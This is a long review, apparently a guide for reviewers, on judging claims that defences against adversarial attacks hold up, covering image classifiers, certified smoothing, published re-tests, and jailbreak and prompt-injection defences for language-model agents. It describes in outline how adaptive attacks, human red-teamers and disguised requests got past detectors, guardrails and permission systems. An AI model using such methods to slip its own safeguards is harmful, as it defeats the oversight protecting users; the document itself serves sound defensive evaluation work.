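Someone might object that no finite number of tests can prove a defence secure, so an adaptive test is no better than a weak one. It's true that both give only an upper bound, but one bound can be much closer to the truth than the other. Let p be the share of defences that are robust, and m the chance that a test misses the weakness in one that isn't. If robust defences always pass, the chance that a defence is robust after passing is

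p / (p + (1 − p)m)

If 20% of defences are robust and a weak test misses 95% of the non-robust ones, passing it raises the chance that a defence is robust from 20% to only 21%. If a good adaptive test misses 20% of the non-robust ones, passing it raises that chance to 56%, which is much better evidence but still not proof.

But nobody knows m for a given test, and calling an attack "adaptive" doesn't make m low. Almost all of the thirteen defences broken in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* had already passed some kind of adaptive test. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) offers a partial solution, which is to plant a weakness and check whether the attack finds it.

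The researchers make many slightly altered copies of one picture, some well inside the permitted limit and some exactly on it. They then retrain only the last layer of the defended model to tell the two groups apart. The new model gives the original picture one label and the copies on the limit another, so every copy on the limit is an adversarial example. If the attack from the defence's paper can't find any adversarial example for this model, it is too weak to support a claim of robustness. The researchers also try random search to see how hard the planted examples are to find.

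The original attacks failed this check for eleven of thirteen published defences. A failed check doesn't prove that a defence is weak, but it means the original test gave no good reason to think the defence was strong. Passing is also limited evidence, because real adversarial examples may be harder to find than planted ones. For a defence that detects attacks, Zimmermann and colleagues require the attack to pass a second version of the check, in which it has to find an example that the detector does flag. An attack that ignores the detector would probably fail one of the two versions.

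Weak attacks are still useful for ruling out bad defences, and they take little effort, so it makes sense to run them first. If a weak attack succeeds within the threat model, the defence has failed and nobody needs to design a stronger attack. He et al. tested Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, on Qwen3-4B. One fixed attack succeeded in 45.7% of cases with Spotlighting and 46.2% without it, so the defence hardly helped against that attack.

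A reviewer learns much less from a pass than from a failure. PromptGuard, a detector, stopped two of the five fixed attacks in every case, but another succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 42% without a defence. Passing one known attack therefore didn't even predict the result for another. Weak tests can still help estimate protection against attackers who only copy published methods, if the reviewer describes the result that way.

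### Certified defences

Certified defences replace the search for harmful inputs with a mathematical proof, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy instead of an upper one.

Randomized smoothing is one of the main methods. To classify a picture, the system makes many copies, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and gives the most common answer. If an attacker alters the picture slightly, its noisy copies will still look much like those of the original, so the vote can change by only a limited amount. If the winning answer has a large enough majority, no small change can overturn it.

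The guaranteed limit, called the radius, is

r = σ × z(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is a cautious estimate of the winner's share of the vote, which has to be above one half. z(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that cuts off the lowest share p of a normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.84, z is about 1 and the radius is about 0.5. More noise increases the radius for the same majority, but it also makes the pictures harder to classify, so the majority tends to shrink.

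*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) reports a guaranteed accuracy of 49% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for changes with an ℓ₂ distance below 127/255, or about 0.5. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so an attacker who changed them all equally could change each by only a third of one brightness level out of 255, while empirical tests often allow changes of eight levels.

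The guarantee covers only changes within the radius, and guaranteed accuracy falls as the radius grows. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a comparison that measures distance as the sum of all the changes. In it, one earlier method guarantees 69.8% accuracy on small photographs at a radius of 0.5, but only 29.2% at a radius of 3.

The proof also covers only one photograph, so the system has to repeat the calculation for each new one. The proof guarantees that small changes to the photograph won't alter the answer, but the answer can still be wrong. If the checker confidently mistakes an impostor for a customer, the system may certify that answer.

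According to *LipNeXt* (2026), certifying one picture takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the model. At 5 milliseconds per run, 10,000 runs one after another would take 50 seconds, which is too slow for an airport gate. The guarantee is also statistical, because the system estimates the vote from a sample, though the chance of wrongly certifying a picture is typically below 0.1%. *LipNeXt* describes even this risk as too high for security-critical uses and proposes avoiding it by limiting how quickly the model's output can change as its input changes. But an ordinary attack test gives no guarantee, so this risk is little reason to prefer one.

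Certified defences usually score lower than the best defences without a guarantee. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote in 2022 that certified defences had not yet matched adversarial training. A reviewer should be careful with this comparison, because a certified score is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, while a test score is an upper bound. A defence with a guaranteed accuracy of 49% may be better than one that scored 60% in a test, if a stronger attack would reduce the 60% to 30%.

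Guarantees are harder to obtain for language models. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that the usual noise doesn't work on text, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, instead alters random characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds in practice, because attack success falls gradually as more characters change.

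*Towards Realistic Guarantees* therefore replaces the assumption with a weaker one, that the attack fails with at least a certain probability, and sets the figures from measurements of two known types of attack. This makes the certificate more realistic but brings back the original problem, since a new attack may survive altered characters better than the two types measured.

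## What happened when published defences were tested again

Since 2017, several teams have retested published defences, usually with attacks designed for each one. Most of the defences did much worse than in their original papers. The conclusions a reviewer can draw depend on how each team chose which defences to test and what it counted as a failure.

### Ten detectors in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested the ten detectors from the first seven papers on detecting adversarial examples. They used two standard sets of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

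The tests covered attackers with three levels of knowledge. An attacker with zero knowledge doesn't know there is a detector. One with limited knowledge knows the type of detector and how its developers trained it, but has to practise on a copy trained with other data. One with perfect knowledge also has the detector's parameters.

Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than their papers claimed, even against the attacker with zero knowledge. Carlini and Wagner had only replaced the older attacks in the papers with a stronger one, without adapting it to the detectors. One detector caught 99% of the adversarial examples made with older attacks. Against the stronger attack, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images.

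The attacker with perfect knowledge got past all ten detectors. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped more but only on simple images. One detector, a network retrained to put adversarial examples in a separate class, caught 98.5% of the digits altered by an attacker who didn't know about it. An attacker who knew about it succeeded every time and had to change the digits only about 10% more than without the defence.

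Carlini and Wagner found that one detector had seemed to work because of a quirk of the MNIST dataset. The detector measured patterns of pixels that hardly vary among ordinary images, and adversarial MNIST digits clearly stood out. They stood out because standard attacks slightly change the pixels at the border of the image, which are almost always exactly zero in MNIST, where each digit sits in the middle of a blank square. On CIFAR-10, the same measurement showed no difference between adversarial and ordinary images. This result gives reviewers good reason to be wary of any defence tested only on MNIST.

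The ten detectors didn't all fail to the same degree. One of them considerably increased how much an attacker had to change an image. It ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off, and flagged images on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, because the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They then redesigned the loss function and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the new attack had to change images about five times as much as an attack on an undefended model, though a person still couldn't see the change. Carlini and Wagner called this the only defence they had not completely broken. If they had stopped after their first attempt, they would have reported that the detector worked fairly well.

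Seven of the ten detectors had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner wrote their own versions. They found the detector with the 28% false-alarm rate very difficult to train, and their copy may have been weaker than the original. But it did reproduce the original result of 99% against older attacks.

### Nine defences from one conference in 2018

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* tested nine of the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. It excluded only two certified defences and one that claimed protection only against black-box attacks. It used each paper's own threat model, in which the attacker had full access to the classifier and the defence but couldn't predict the defence's random choices.

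Seven of the nine defences relied on masked gradients. The researchers circumvented six of these completely and one partly. The one they partly circumvented was Defense-GAN, which replaces each picture with a similar one from a generative model. It still classified 55% of handwritten digits correctly under attack. Later summaries often say that the researchers broke seven of nine, and the paper's conclusion uses a similar phrase, so the abstract is a better source for the figures.

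For four of the seven, the paper gives both the original claim and the new result as robust accuracy:

| Defence | What it does | Claimed | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | Turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Removes or rebuilds parts of the picture | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
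| PixelDefend | Replaces the picture with a more probable one nearby | 46% | 9% |

Two of these papers had mentioned a stronger attack and dismissed it. The random resizing paper described an attack on a wider range of random choices as "computationally impossible", and PixelDefend described attacking the whole system at once as too difficult. The later team carried out both attacks. When a paper rules out an attack as too difficult, a reviewer should record the attack as untried.

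The two defences that didn't rely on masked gradients both used adversarial training, and the researchers could not disprove their claims. The standard version had a robust accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each colour value by about eight brightness levels. With half that limit, the standard version scored more than 70%, while the other defence, called cascade adversarial training, reached only about 15%. Cascade adversarial training was a weak defence, but its claim held up because its authors had used a strong attack themselves and reported a similarly low figure of 16%.

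### Thirteen defences in 2020

By 2020, far more researchers were testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports that almost no papers in the 2017 sample included such tests, compared with one third in the 2018 sample and nearly all of the thirteen in its own sample. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, reports that three of the thirteen had no such test, so "nearly all" means ten of thirteen, or 77%.

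These shares come from three small samples, so they show the direction of the change better than its size. They also depend on what counts as a test. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, all nine of the 2018 papers argued that their methods were robust to adaptive attacks, but only a third had evaluated them against such attacks. Access to code improved over the same period. Three of the ten detectors in the 2017 sample had public code, four of the nine defences in the 2018 sample had complete code, and the 2020 team could get code for all thirteen defences in its sample.

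The 2020 team chose defences that illustrated different ideas, and reported results for every defence it had initially selected. It gave the attacker full knowledge of each model and kept to the limits in the original papers. All thirteen defences were substantially less robust than claimed, and most were no better than a baseline model. The team also sent its findings to the developers, who accepted that the attacks worked on twelve of the defences and didn't reply about the other. This makes it unlikely that the team misunderstood the defences or tested faulty copies.

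The defence that keeps only the k largest values in each layer had a claimed robust accuracy of 13.1% alone and 50.0% with adversarial training. When the team tested it again, these fell to 0% and 0.16%. Adversarial training alone does much better than 0.16%, so adding the defence removed nearly all the benefit of that training.

Another defence, *The Odds are Odd*, adds random noise to an input and flags the input if the model's scores change in an unusual way. Its developers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. It detected none of the images produced by the team's final attack, but it wrongly flagged some ordinary images.

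In a third case, the team found that the defence used so much randomness that it misclassified an unaltered digit 5% to 10% of the time. Anyone could eventually get a wrong answer just by resubmitting the same unaltered digit. With five attempts, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95⁵ to 1 − 0.90⁵, or 23% to 41%. The developers could reduce the error rate by averaging over more random samples, but the system would then take longer to run.

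### Why adaptive tests by a defence's own authors failed

Ten of the thirteen teams that proposed defences had tried to break their own and failed. The 2020 team succeeded with well-known methods, so the earlier teams didn't lack the tools. The earlier teams' attacks were more complicated than the ones that worked. An attack with several competing goals is hard to tune, and when it fails, it is hard to tell why.

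Some papers tested their defence with an attack adapted to only part of it. The detector in *The Odds are Odd* flags an image if the model's answer changes under noise or if the model is unusually confident. *The Odds are Odd* tested the detector against an attack designed to withstand the noise, but this attack pushed the model's confidence far above normal, so the detector still caught most of the altered images. The later team instead made each altered image produce scores like those of an ordinary image from another class, which avoided both signs.

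Other papers used a loss function that didn't measure whether the attack succeeded. An attack can optimise such a loss extremely well and still leave the model's answer unchanged. Running it for longer doesn't help.

Authors also stopped their attacks too early or relied on attacks that could not have disproved their claims. In the original tests of the defence that keeps the k largest values, attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps. Its authors described adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy of the model as the strongest black-box attack. According to the 2020 team, even the best attacks of this kind typically succeed less than half of the time. Such attacks therefore can't disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%, and the claims for this defence were 13.1% and 50.0%.

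Carlini adds an explanation based on incentives. Someone who spends six months building a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish, because conferences rarely accept negative results. A good test takes time, and authors have little reason to do one if nobody demands it, though he doesn't accuse anyone of testing badly on purpose. Reviewers often can't tell a good test from a bad one. Each of the latest conferences had received between 50 and 100 papers on defences, too many for the few people with experience of breaking them to review.

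People who re-test defences have an incentive to show that the defences fail, so a reviewer should check their work too, including whether they stayed within the original threat model.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Testing every defence with the same strong attacks makes the results depend less on the skill of the people who developed it. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack for this purpose in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They ran it on more than 50 models from papers at leading conferences. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack isn't adapted to any particular defence, so these results show that many papers had overstated robustness even against a general-purpose attack.

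RobustBench, a public leaderboard that also dates from 2020, ranks image classifiers mainly by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. It generally accepts only models that give the same answer every time, have usable gradients and don't run an optimisation procedure on each input. AutoAttack is less reliable on other models. The rule keeps many misleading results off the leaderboard, but it also excludes several families of defences.

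Variants of adversarial training have dominated the top of the CIFAR-10 ranking. By 2024, the best published model classified about 74% of images correctly when an attacker could change each colour value by up to eight brightness levels. The comparable figure in the 2018 re-test was 47%, so defences have improved, but slowly. A good undefended classifier gets about 95% of these small images right when nobody has altered them.

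"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (2020) argues that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences it tested. If that is right, a listing on RobustBench is good evidence that a defence has passed a demanding standard test, but someone still needs to design an attack specifically for that defence.

### Graphs, privacy and printed patches

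Similar problems have been found outside image classification. A graph neural network classifies items partly by the links between them, such as payments between bank accounts, and an attacker may be able to add or remove some of these links. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022) tested seven popular defences, chosen to cover the main approaches. Almost all earlier work on such defences had used non-adaptive attacks. Against attacks designed for each defence, most of the seven did no better, or only slightly better, than an undefended network.

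In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined five defences against privacy attacks such as membership inference. The original tests had used weak attacks and averaged the results over many people's records, which can hide a serious leak. If an attacker can identify 10 of 10,000 training records with certainty and can only guess at the rest, the attacker's overall accuracy will be barely above chance, even though ten people have lost their privacy completely. Aerni and colleagues looked at the most vulnerable records and found that earlier tests had underestimated the leakage by about a factor of ten. None of the five defences could compete with a well-tuned version of an older method that adds random noise during training.

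The results for adversarial patches are more mixed. A patch is a printed pattern that an attacker can wear or attach to an object, for example to stop a camera system from detecting a person. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) selected eleven defences they considered representative. Nine were empirical, with no guarantee, and two were certified. They used full access to the object detectors to create 94 types of patch, which they applied to 94,000 images.

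Average precision combines how many people a detector finds with how often it is right. Without a defence, it averaged 31%. Against patches made without regard to the defence, the nine empirical defences raised this average to between 56% (DIFFender) and 77%. Zmask averaged 57% but fell to 6% against its worst combination of patch and detector.

When the attacker adapted the patches to each defence, several defences became much less effective, and SAC was especially easy to bypass. PAD remained relatively robust. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to its large, complex segmentation model, which makes attacks hard to optimise, and they attribute DIFFender's resistance to its randomness. Both explanations should worry a reviewer, because hard optimisation and randomness are also typical of defences that mask gradients.

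The explanation given for Zmask and Jedi is more convincing. These defences check for properties that patches seem to need to work, such as unusually strong activity inside the model. An attacker who suppresses such a property also weakens the patch. This trade-off would be unavoidable if there is no other way to make an effective patch.

PAD also shows why one good result isn't enough to judge a defence. Several other defences did better on photographs of printed patches, because PAD sometimes misidentified people as patches and removed them. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image.

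### Language models and the return to fixed prompts

When researchers turned to language models, many went back to fixed tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites eight publications that test defences by reusing published sets of malicious prompts. Researchers who do use a search attack usually take a general one from earlier work and run it with little computing power. The paper calls the situation "strictly worse" than it was in adversarial machine learning a decade earlier. This may be too harsh, since almost nobody in the 2017 sample had used adaptive attacks either. The paper doesn't count how many language-model papers include an adaptive test, so there is no figure to compare with the 77% from 2020.

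They say the change happened partly because a fixed list of prompts is much easier to use. For image classifiers, a researcher can write a short program that reliably finds adversarial examples with little computation. Automated attacks on language models are slow, need a lot of computation and are hard to tune, and skilled people often do better.

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve well-known defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, chosen to cover a wide range of techniques. For each defence, they ran the type of automated search they thought most likely to succeed. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. They assumed the attacker knew the defence's design and had plenty of computing power. They checked the successful attacks by hand, in case the scoring system had wrongly counted some as successes.

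Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but in the new tests the rates were above 90% for most of the twelve defences. Against two defences that change only the wording around untrusted text, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95%. The human participants succeeded in every scenario the team gave them, although a fixed attack had succeeded in none.

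The twelve percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each one on its own paper's benchmark. They also measured whether a defence can fail, not how much effort this takes. A defence that makes an attack take a day of computing instead of a few seconds would count as broken. It might still be useful to a company whose attackers give up sooner, but its authors should then claim that it makes attacks take longer.

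Other teams have reached similar results. Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, bypassed all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* extends this to agents that read web pages from screenshots. The attacker knew how each defence worked but didn't have its parameters, and could revise each page in up to ten rounds. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the attacker's final action before any alarm. The average success rate was about 92%, both for ten defence set-ups on one type of agent and for eleven on another, though many of the set-ups were the same for both agents.

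### What held up better

Among defences for image classifiers, adversarial training has the best record. It held up in the 2018 re-test, later teams used it as their baseline, and its variants lead RobustBench. But its protection is limited, since at the accurate figure of 47% the model still fails on more than half of the images.

Certified defences keep their guarantee no matter how the attacker adapts, but they may look worse in a comparison. In one test with a single patch per image, Zheng and colleagues measured an average precision of about 69% for each of the two certified defences and 87% for the best empirical ones. The attacker hadn't adapted the patch to the defences, so a better attack could lower the 87%.

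For language-model agents, the most encouraging results come from defences placed outside the model. These defences apply rules to the agent's actions rather than trying to recognise malicious text. For example, an agent that summarises emails might have no permission to send money, whatever instructions an email contains. The rule can hold even if an attacker has completely misled the model.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested one of these systems, Progent, which limits the tools an agent may use. They used a small open model and ran every test three times. They aimed their adaptive attack at the one part of Progent that relies on a language model, which writes and updates the rules. These are the average attack success rates:

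| Type of task | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Email and calendar | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The email and calendar tasks contribute nothing to the comparison, because the small model did not follow the injected instructions even without a defence. Without these tasks, average attack success is about 39% with no defence, 6% with Progent under the standard attack, and 4% with Progent under the adaptive attack. Progent still reduced attack success about sixfold, and the adaptive attack did no better overall.

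This result is much weaker evidence than it appears in the table. An adaptive attack that does worse than a standard one may just be a bad attack. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the changes meant to get past Progent also made the agent less likely to obey the attack. The adaptive attack did better on the banking tasks, but they dismiss the rise of 1.8 percentage points as within one standard deviation. It is larger than the standard deviation of either figure (0.7 and 1.3), though three runs are too few to show whether the rise is real.

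The researchers also work for a company that builds such tools, and their paper has not been peer reviewed. They disclose this and most of the other limits. They didn't try an attack that uses only permitted actions, which is the obvious way around a permission system. Progent's developers had earlier reported success rates of 0.5% to 4.2% for their adaptive attacks, using a stronger model. The two results agree, but both teams chose to attack the same component.

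Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%, and the defended runs needed about fifteen times as many calls to a language model. The earlier measurements on GPT-4o-mini had shown Progent to be fast, so its overhead seems to depend heavily on its configuration.

Some defended models resist attacks only partly. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's published results for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, on prompt injection in coding tasks. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the figures for ten and a hundred attempts would be 38% and 99%. The measured rates are lower, so the model evidently resisted some attacks even when they were repeated, but a reader who saw only the 4.7% would badly underestimate the risk from an attacker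 who keeps trying. Reviewers should record the number of attempts with every success rate.

### Why the samples don't give a failure rate

Results such as "twelve of twelve" and "thirteen of thirteen" don't give the failure rate of published defences. Even if Nasr and colleagues had drawn their twelve at random, up to 22% of all such defences could still be sound, at the usual 95% confidence level. They didn't draw them at random, so even that limit doesn't apply.

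Choosing defences for variety can greatly distort the measured failure rate. If 80 of 100 published defences are versions of one sound idea and the other 20 each rely on a different trick that fails, the true failure rate is 20%. A team that picks one example of each idea will test 21 defences and break 20 of them, or 95%.

Other choices could raise or lower the failure rate. Well-known defences attract more attacks, but they may also be better than the many that never reached a leading conference. The 2018 re-test comes closest to a complete count, since it covered every defence at one conference that met a stated rule. Seven of those nine defences failed at least partly. If the three that the researchers excluded all met their more limited claims, the rate for the conference would be seven of twelve, or 58%.

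A few people did much of the re-testing. Carlini took part in the re-tests of 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2025, and Tramèr in those of 2020 and 2025 as well as the one on privacy. Their experience makes them more likely to find a weakness if there is one, so an ordinary attacker might not have succeeded as often. The results also partly reflect which defences interested them.

How the researchers chose which defences to re-test doesn't weaken the evidence about each one. Random resizing, for example, fell to 0% accuracy within its own threat model. If nobody has re-tested a defence, the record gives a reviewer reason to look closely at the attacks in its original evaluation, but not to assign it a 90% chance of failure.

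## How to record and grade the evidence for a defence

Few researchers re-test other people's defences. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues put the ratio at one re-testing paper for every ten that propose a defence. A reviewer therefore usually has to judge a defence from its original paper, by recording what the developers tested and grading how well the results support their claim. The grade applies to the evidence, so a good defence may still get a low grade. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, which breaks thirteen defences, makes the same distinction. It assesses whether each original evaluation was appropriate and does not claim that the techniques have no merit.

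### What to extract from each paper

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker's goal and the changes the attacker may make |
| Attacker's knowledge | What the attacker in the test knew, and what stayed secret |
| Attacks and search budget | Each attack, with its steps, queries or attempts and other settings |
| Fit to the defence | Whether anyone changed the attack for this defence, and how |
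| Clean performance | Results without an attack, with and without the defence |
| Code | Whether the code and the tested model are public |
| Who ran the test | The developers, an independent team or a company with a product to sell |

Carlini and colleagues put the threat model first because without one, either no experiment could prove a defence's claim wrong or almost any experiment could. They also say that any information a defence keeps secret must be easy for the owner to replace and must not be something an attacker can work out by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for every input meet both conditions, but a single random vector that the system adds to every output fails the second, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

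An attack's name says little about how thoroughly a defence was tested unless the search budget is also recorded. For small colour images and the usual limit of eight brightness levels on each change, Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks to need 100 to 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. They see few situations in which a real attacker could compute 100 steps but not 1,000, so a developer who stopped at 20 has probably tested against an attacker who gives up unrealistically early.

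When a paper calls an attack "adaptive", a reviewer should also record what the testers changed to fit the attack to the defence, such as the loss function, and which parts of the defence the attack took into account. Carlini and colleagues ask for attacks on the complete defence, from input to final answer.

Public code makes an independent test much more likely. The team that re-tested the 2018 conference defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. The developers should also release the model they tested, because a retrained copy may behave differently.

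These items come largely from the checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019. It separates severe flaws, which can invalidate a claim on their own, from common pitfalls and checks that apply only to some defences. Lacking a threat model or an adaptive attack is a severe flaw. But Carlini and colleagues call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. A useless defence could satisfy every item, and adversarial training, one of the strongest defences known at the time, did not satisfy them all.

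### Warning signs in the reported numbers

A reviewer can find some failed attacks without running any code. Here are invented results for a classifier with ten equally common classes:

| Attack | Limit (brightness levels) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based, 1 step | 8 | 61% |
| Gradient-based, 100 steps | 8 | 62% |
| Gradient-based, 100 steps | 128 | 41% |
| Black-box | 8 | 55% |

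An attack that works could not leave accuracy at 41%. An attacker who can change every colour value by 128 levels out of 255 can turn any picture into the same solid grey, so the classifier can only guess and will be right 10% of the time. With no limit on the changes, accuracy should fall to zero, because the attacker can replace the picture with one from another class.

The extra 99 steps also made no useful difference. More steps should strengthen an attack at first, then stop helping once it converges. If 100 and 200 steps give the same result, the attack has probably converged, but if 1 and 100 steps do, it probably never made progress. If accuracy is still falling when the steps double, the testers stopped too early.

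The black-box attack fooled the model on more pictures than the gradient-based attack did, although it had less information. The gradient-based attack therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 7% of the pictures. Whatever the cause, the developers can't claim more than 55% accuracy under attack.

Some datasets limit how large a change an attack should need. In MNIST, the median ℓ₂ distance from a digit to the most similar one with a different label is less than 9, so if a paper reports that attackers typically need a larger change, something is wrong with the attack.

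Many papers leave out the tests that would reveal these problems. The reviewer should then write "not reported" rather than "no warning signs".

### Checking the attack itself

If the code is public, a reviewer can examine the attack while it runs. *Indicators of Attack Failure* describes six automatic checks for attacks that follow gradients:

| Problem | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or produces an error | Approximate the part that has no gradient |
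| Unstable gradient | The loss changes by 10% or more for tiny changes to the input | Average over many random variations |
| Discarded success | An earlier step fooled the model, but the final one didn't | Return the best result instead of the last |
| Stopped too early | The last ten steps still brought at least 1% of the total improvement | Use more or larger steps |
| Wrong target | The attack fools a stand-in but not the defended model | Include every part of the defence |
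| Stuck search | The attack fails even without limits | Change the loss function |

The researchers found that the four most popular software libraries for these attacks contained the bug that discards successful attacks. The bug affected 23 of 100 pictures in the original test of the defence that keeps only the k largest values. A reviewer should therefore record which library and version the testers used.

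The researchers tried the checks on seven defences, most chosen because other teams had already shown that the original tests were wrong. The checks flagged at least one problem in every original test and none in two sound evaluations. After the researchers applied the remedies, the seven defences' robust accuracy fell from 32–95% to 9% for one defence and 3% or less for the other six.

Their results also show that measured robustness can depend heavily on one attack setting. They ran AutoPGD, an attack that adjusts its own step size, with two loss functions. Against one defence, the first loss function left robust accuracy at 99% and the second reduced it to 0%. Against another defence, the first reduced it to 3% and the second left it at 68%.

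When the researchers checked six newer models, the attack got stuck on between two and ten of the ten pictures they sampled for each. They call all six evaluations unreliable, which seems a little strong, since they did not show that any of the models was less robust than claimed. The failures are a good reason to want a better attack, but they do not count as a break. The researchers also warn that an attack may still be too weak even if their checks find no problem with it.

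The test with a planted weakness can also reveal other mistakes. Zimmermann and colleagues require an attack to find the planted adversarial example in at least 95% of cases. For one defence that nobody had broken, the original attack found the planted example in 4% of cases because a bug made the model behave differently during the attack. They fixed the bug and increased the number of attack steps from 20 to 75. The attack then always found the planted example, and it reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

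The test missed two flawed evaluations. In one, the attack pushed the model away from its current answer instead of the correct answer, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't detect this flaw because the model with the planted weakness labels every original picture correctly. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random search succeeded more than 75% of the time. A reviewer should therefore record random search's success rate next to the attack's score.

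Four of the stronger attacks that later broke defences also failed the test. An attack can refute a claim of robustness without being the best possible attack. A failed test therefore weakens evidence that a defence is robust, but not evidence that an attack broke it.

### How far the checklist carries over to language models

The 2019 checklist mainly concerns image classifiers, and its authors note that language is very different because text consists of separate symbols. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that security problems for language models are harder to define, to solve and to evaluate. Some of the checks therefore need changing:

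| Check | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on changes | A maximum change to each colour value | Usually none, so record access and attempts |
| Attack without limits | Accuracy should fall to zero | No direct equivalent, so test the attack on an undefended model |
| More search | Success should rise, then level off | The same, counting attempts or rounds |
| Black-box beats white-box | A warning sign | Often normal, because gradients work badly on text |
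| Clean performance | Accuracy on one test set | Usefulness on many tasks, and refusals of harmless requests |
| Public model | The model the developers tested | Often unavailable, so record the version and date |

Reviewers can easily overlook that the black-box check works differently for text than for images. According to Rando and colleagues, gradient-based methods for text are sometimes little better than random search, so a reviewer who applied the image rule would see signs of gradient masking in almost every evaluation. It is more dangerous to make the opposite mistake and trust a defence because a gradient-based attack on a language model failed, since that failure is very weak evidence that the defence works.

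It is also harder to tell whether an attack has succeeded. An image classifier's answer is right or wrong, but someone has to decide whether a language model's text is harmful. Researchers usually give this job to another language model, called a judge. Rando and colleagues point out that many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. A judge may also be vulnerable to attacks. And if a defence filters outputs in much the same way as the judge rates them, it will score almost perfectly while letting through the harmful outputs that both miss.

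Providers may update commercial models without notice. Two teams that test the "same" model a month apart may therefore get different results because the model changed, and neither team could find out.

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections. Some researchers think the problems look harder only because the field has moved from artificial problems to real ones. Others think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because there are certain outputs a model should not produce in any context. Rando and colleagues reply that people can express the same dangerous knowledge in many ways or split it into harmless-looking questions. A third objection is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average, but see little improvement against the strongest attacks.

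Their argument is convincing for jailbreaks but somewhat weaker for prompt injection. They acknowledge that a tester can often check directly, without a judge, whether an agent sent an email it shouldn't have. Reviewers can give such results more weight, although an attacker can still phrase an injection in unlimited ways and realistic test environments take a lot of work to build.

### What the defence could read

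The 2019 checklist requires testers to give the attacker full access to the defence, but it does not forbid giving the defence information that it would not have in use. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) show in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that such information can change the result completely.

They studied a guardrail, a separate model that checks each request before the main model sees it. When this guard blocks a request, the user gets a fixed refusal message and the main model never answers. The researchers could therefore count the guard's refusals and the main model's own refusals separately. They used the same guard, main models and 100 harmful requests in three settings:

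| What the guard could read | Guard's refusals | Main model's refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A part of the input that didn't contain the request | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request that the attacker sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

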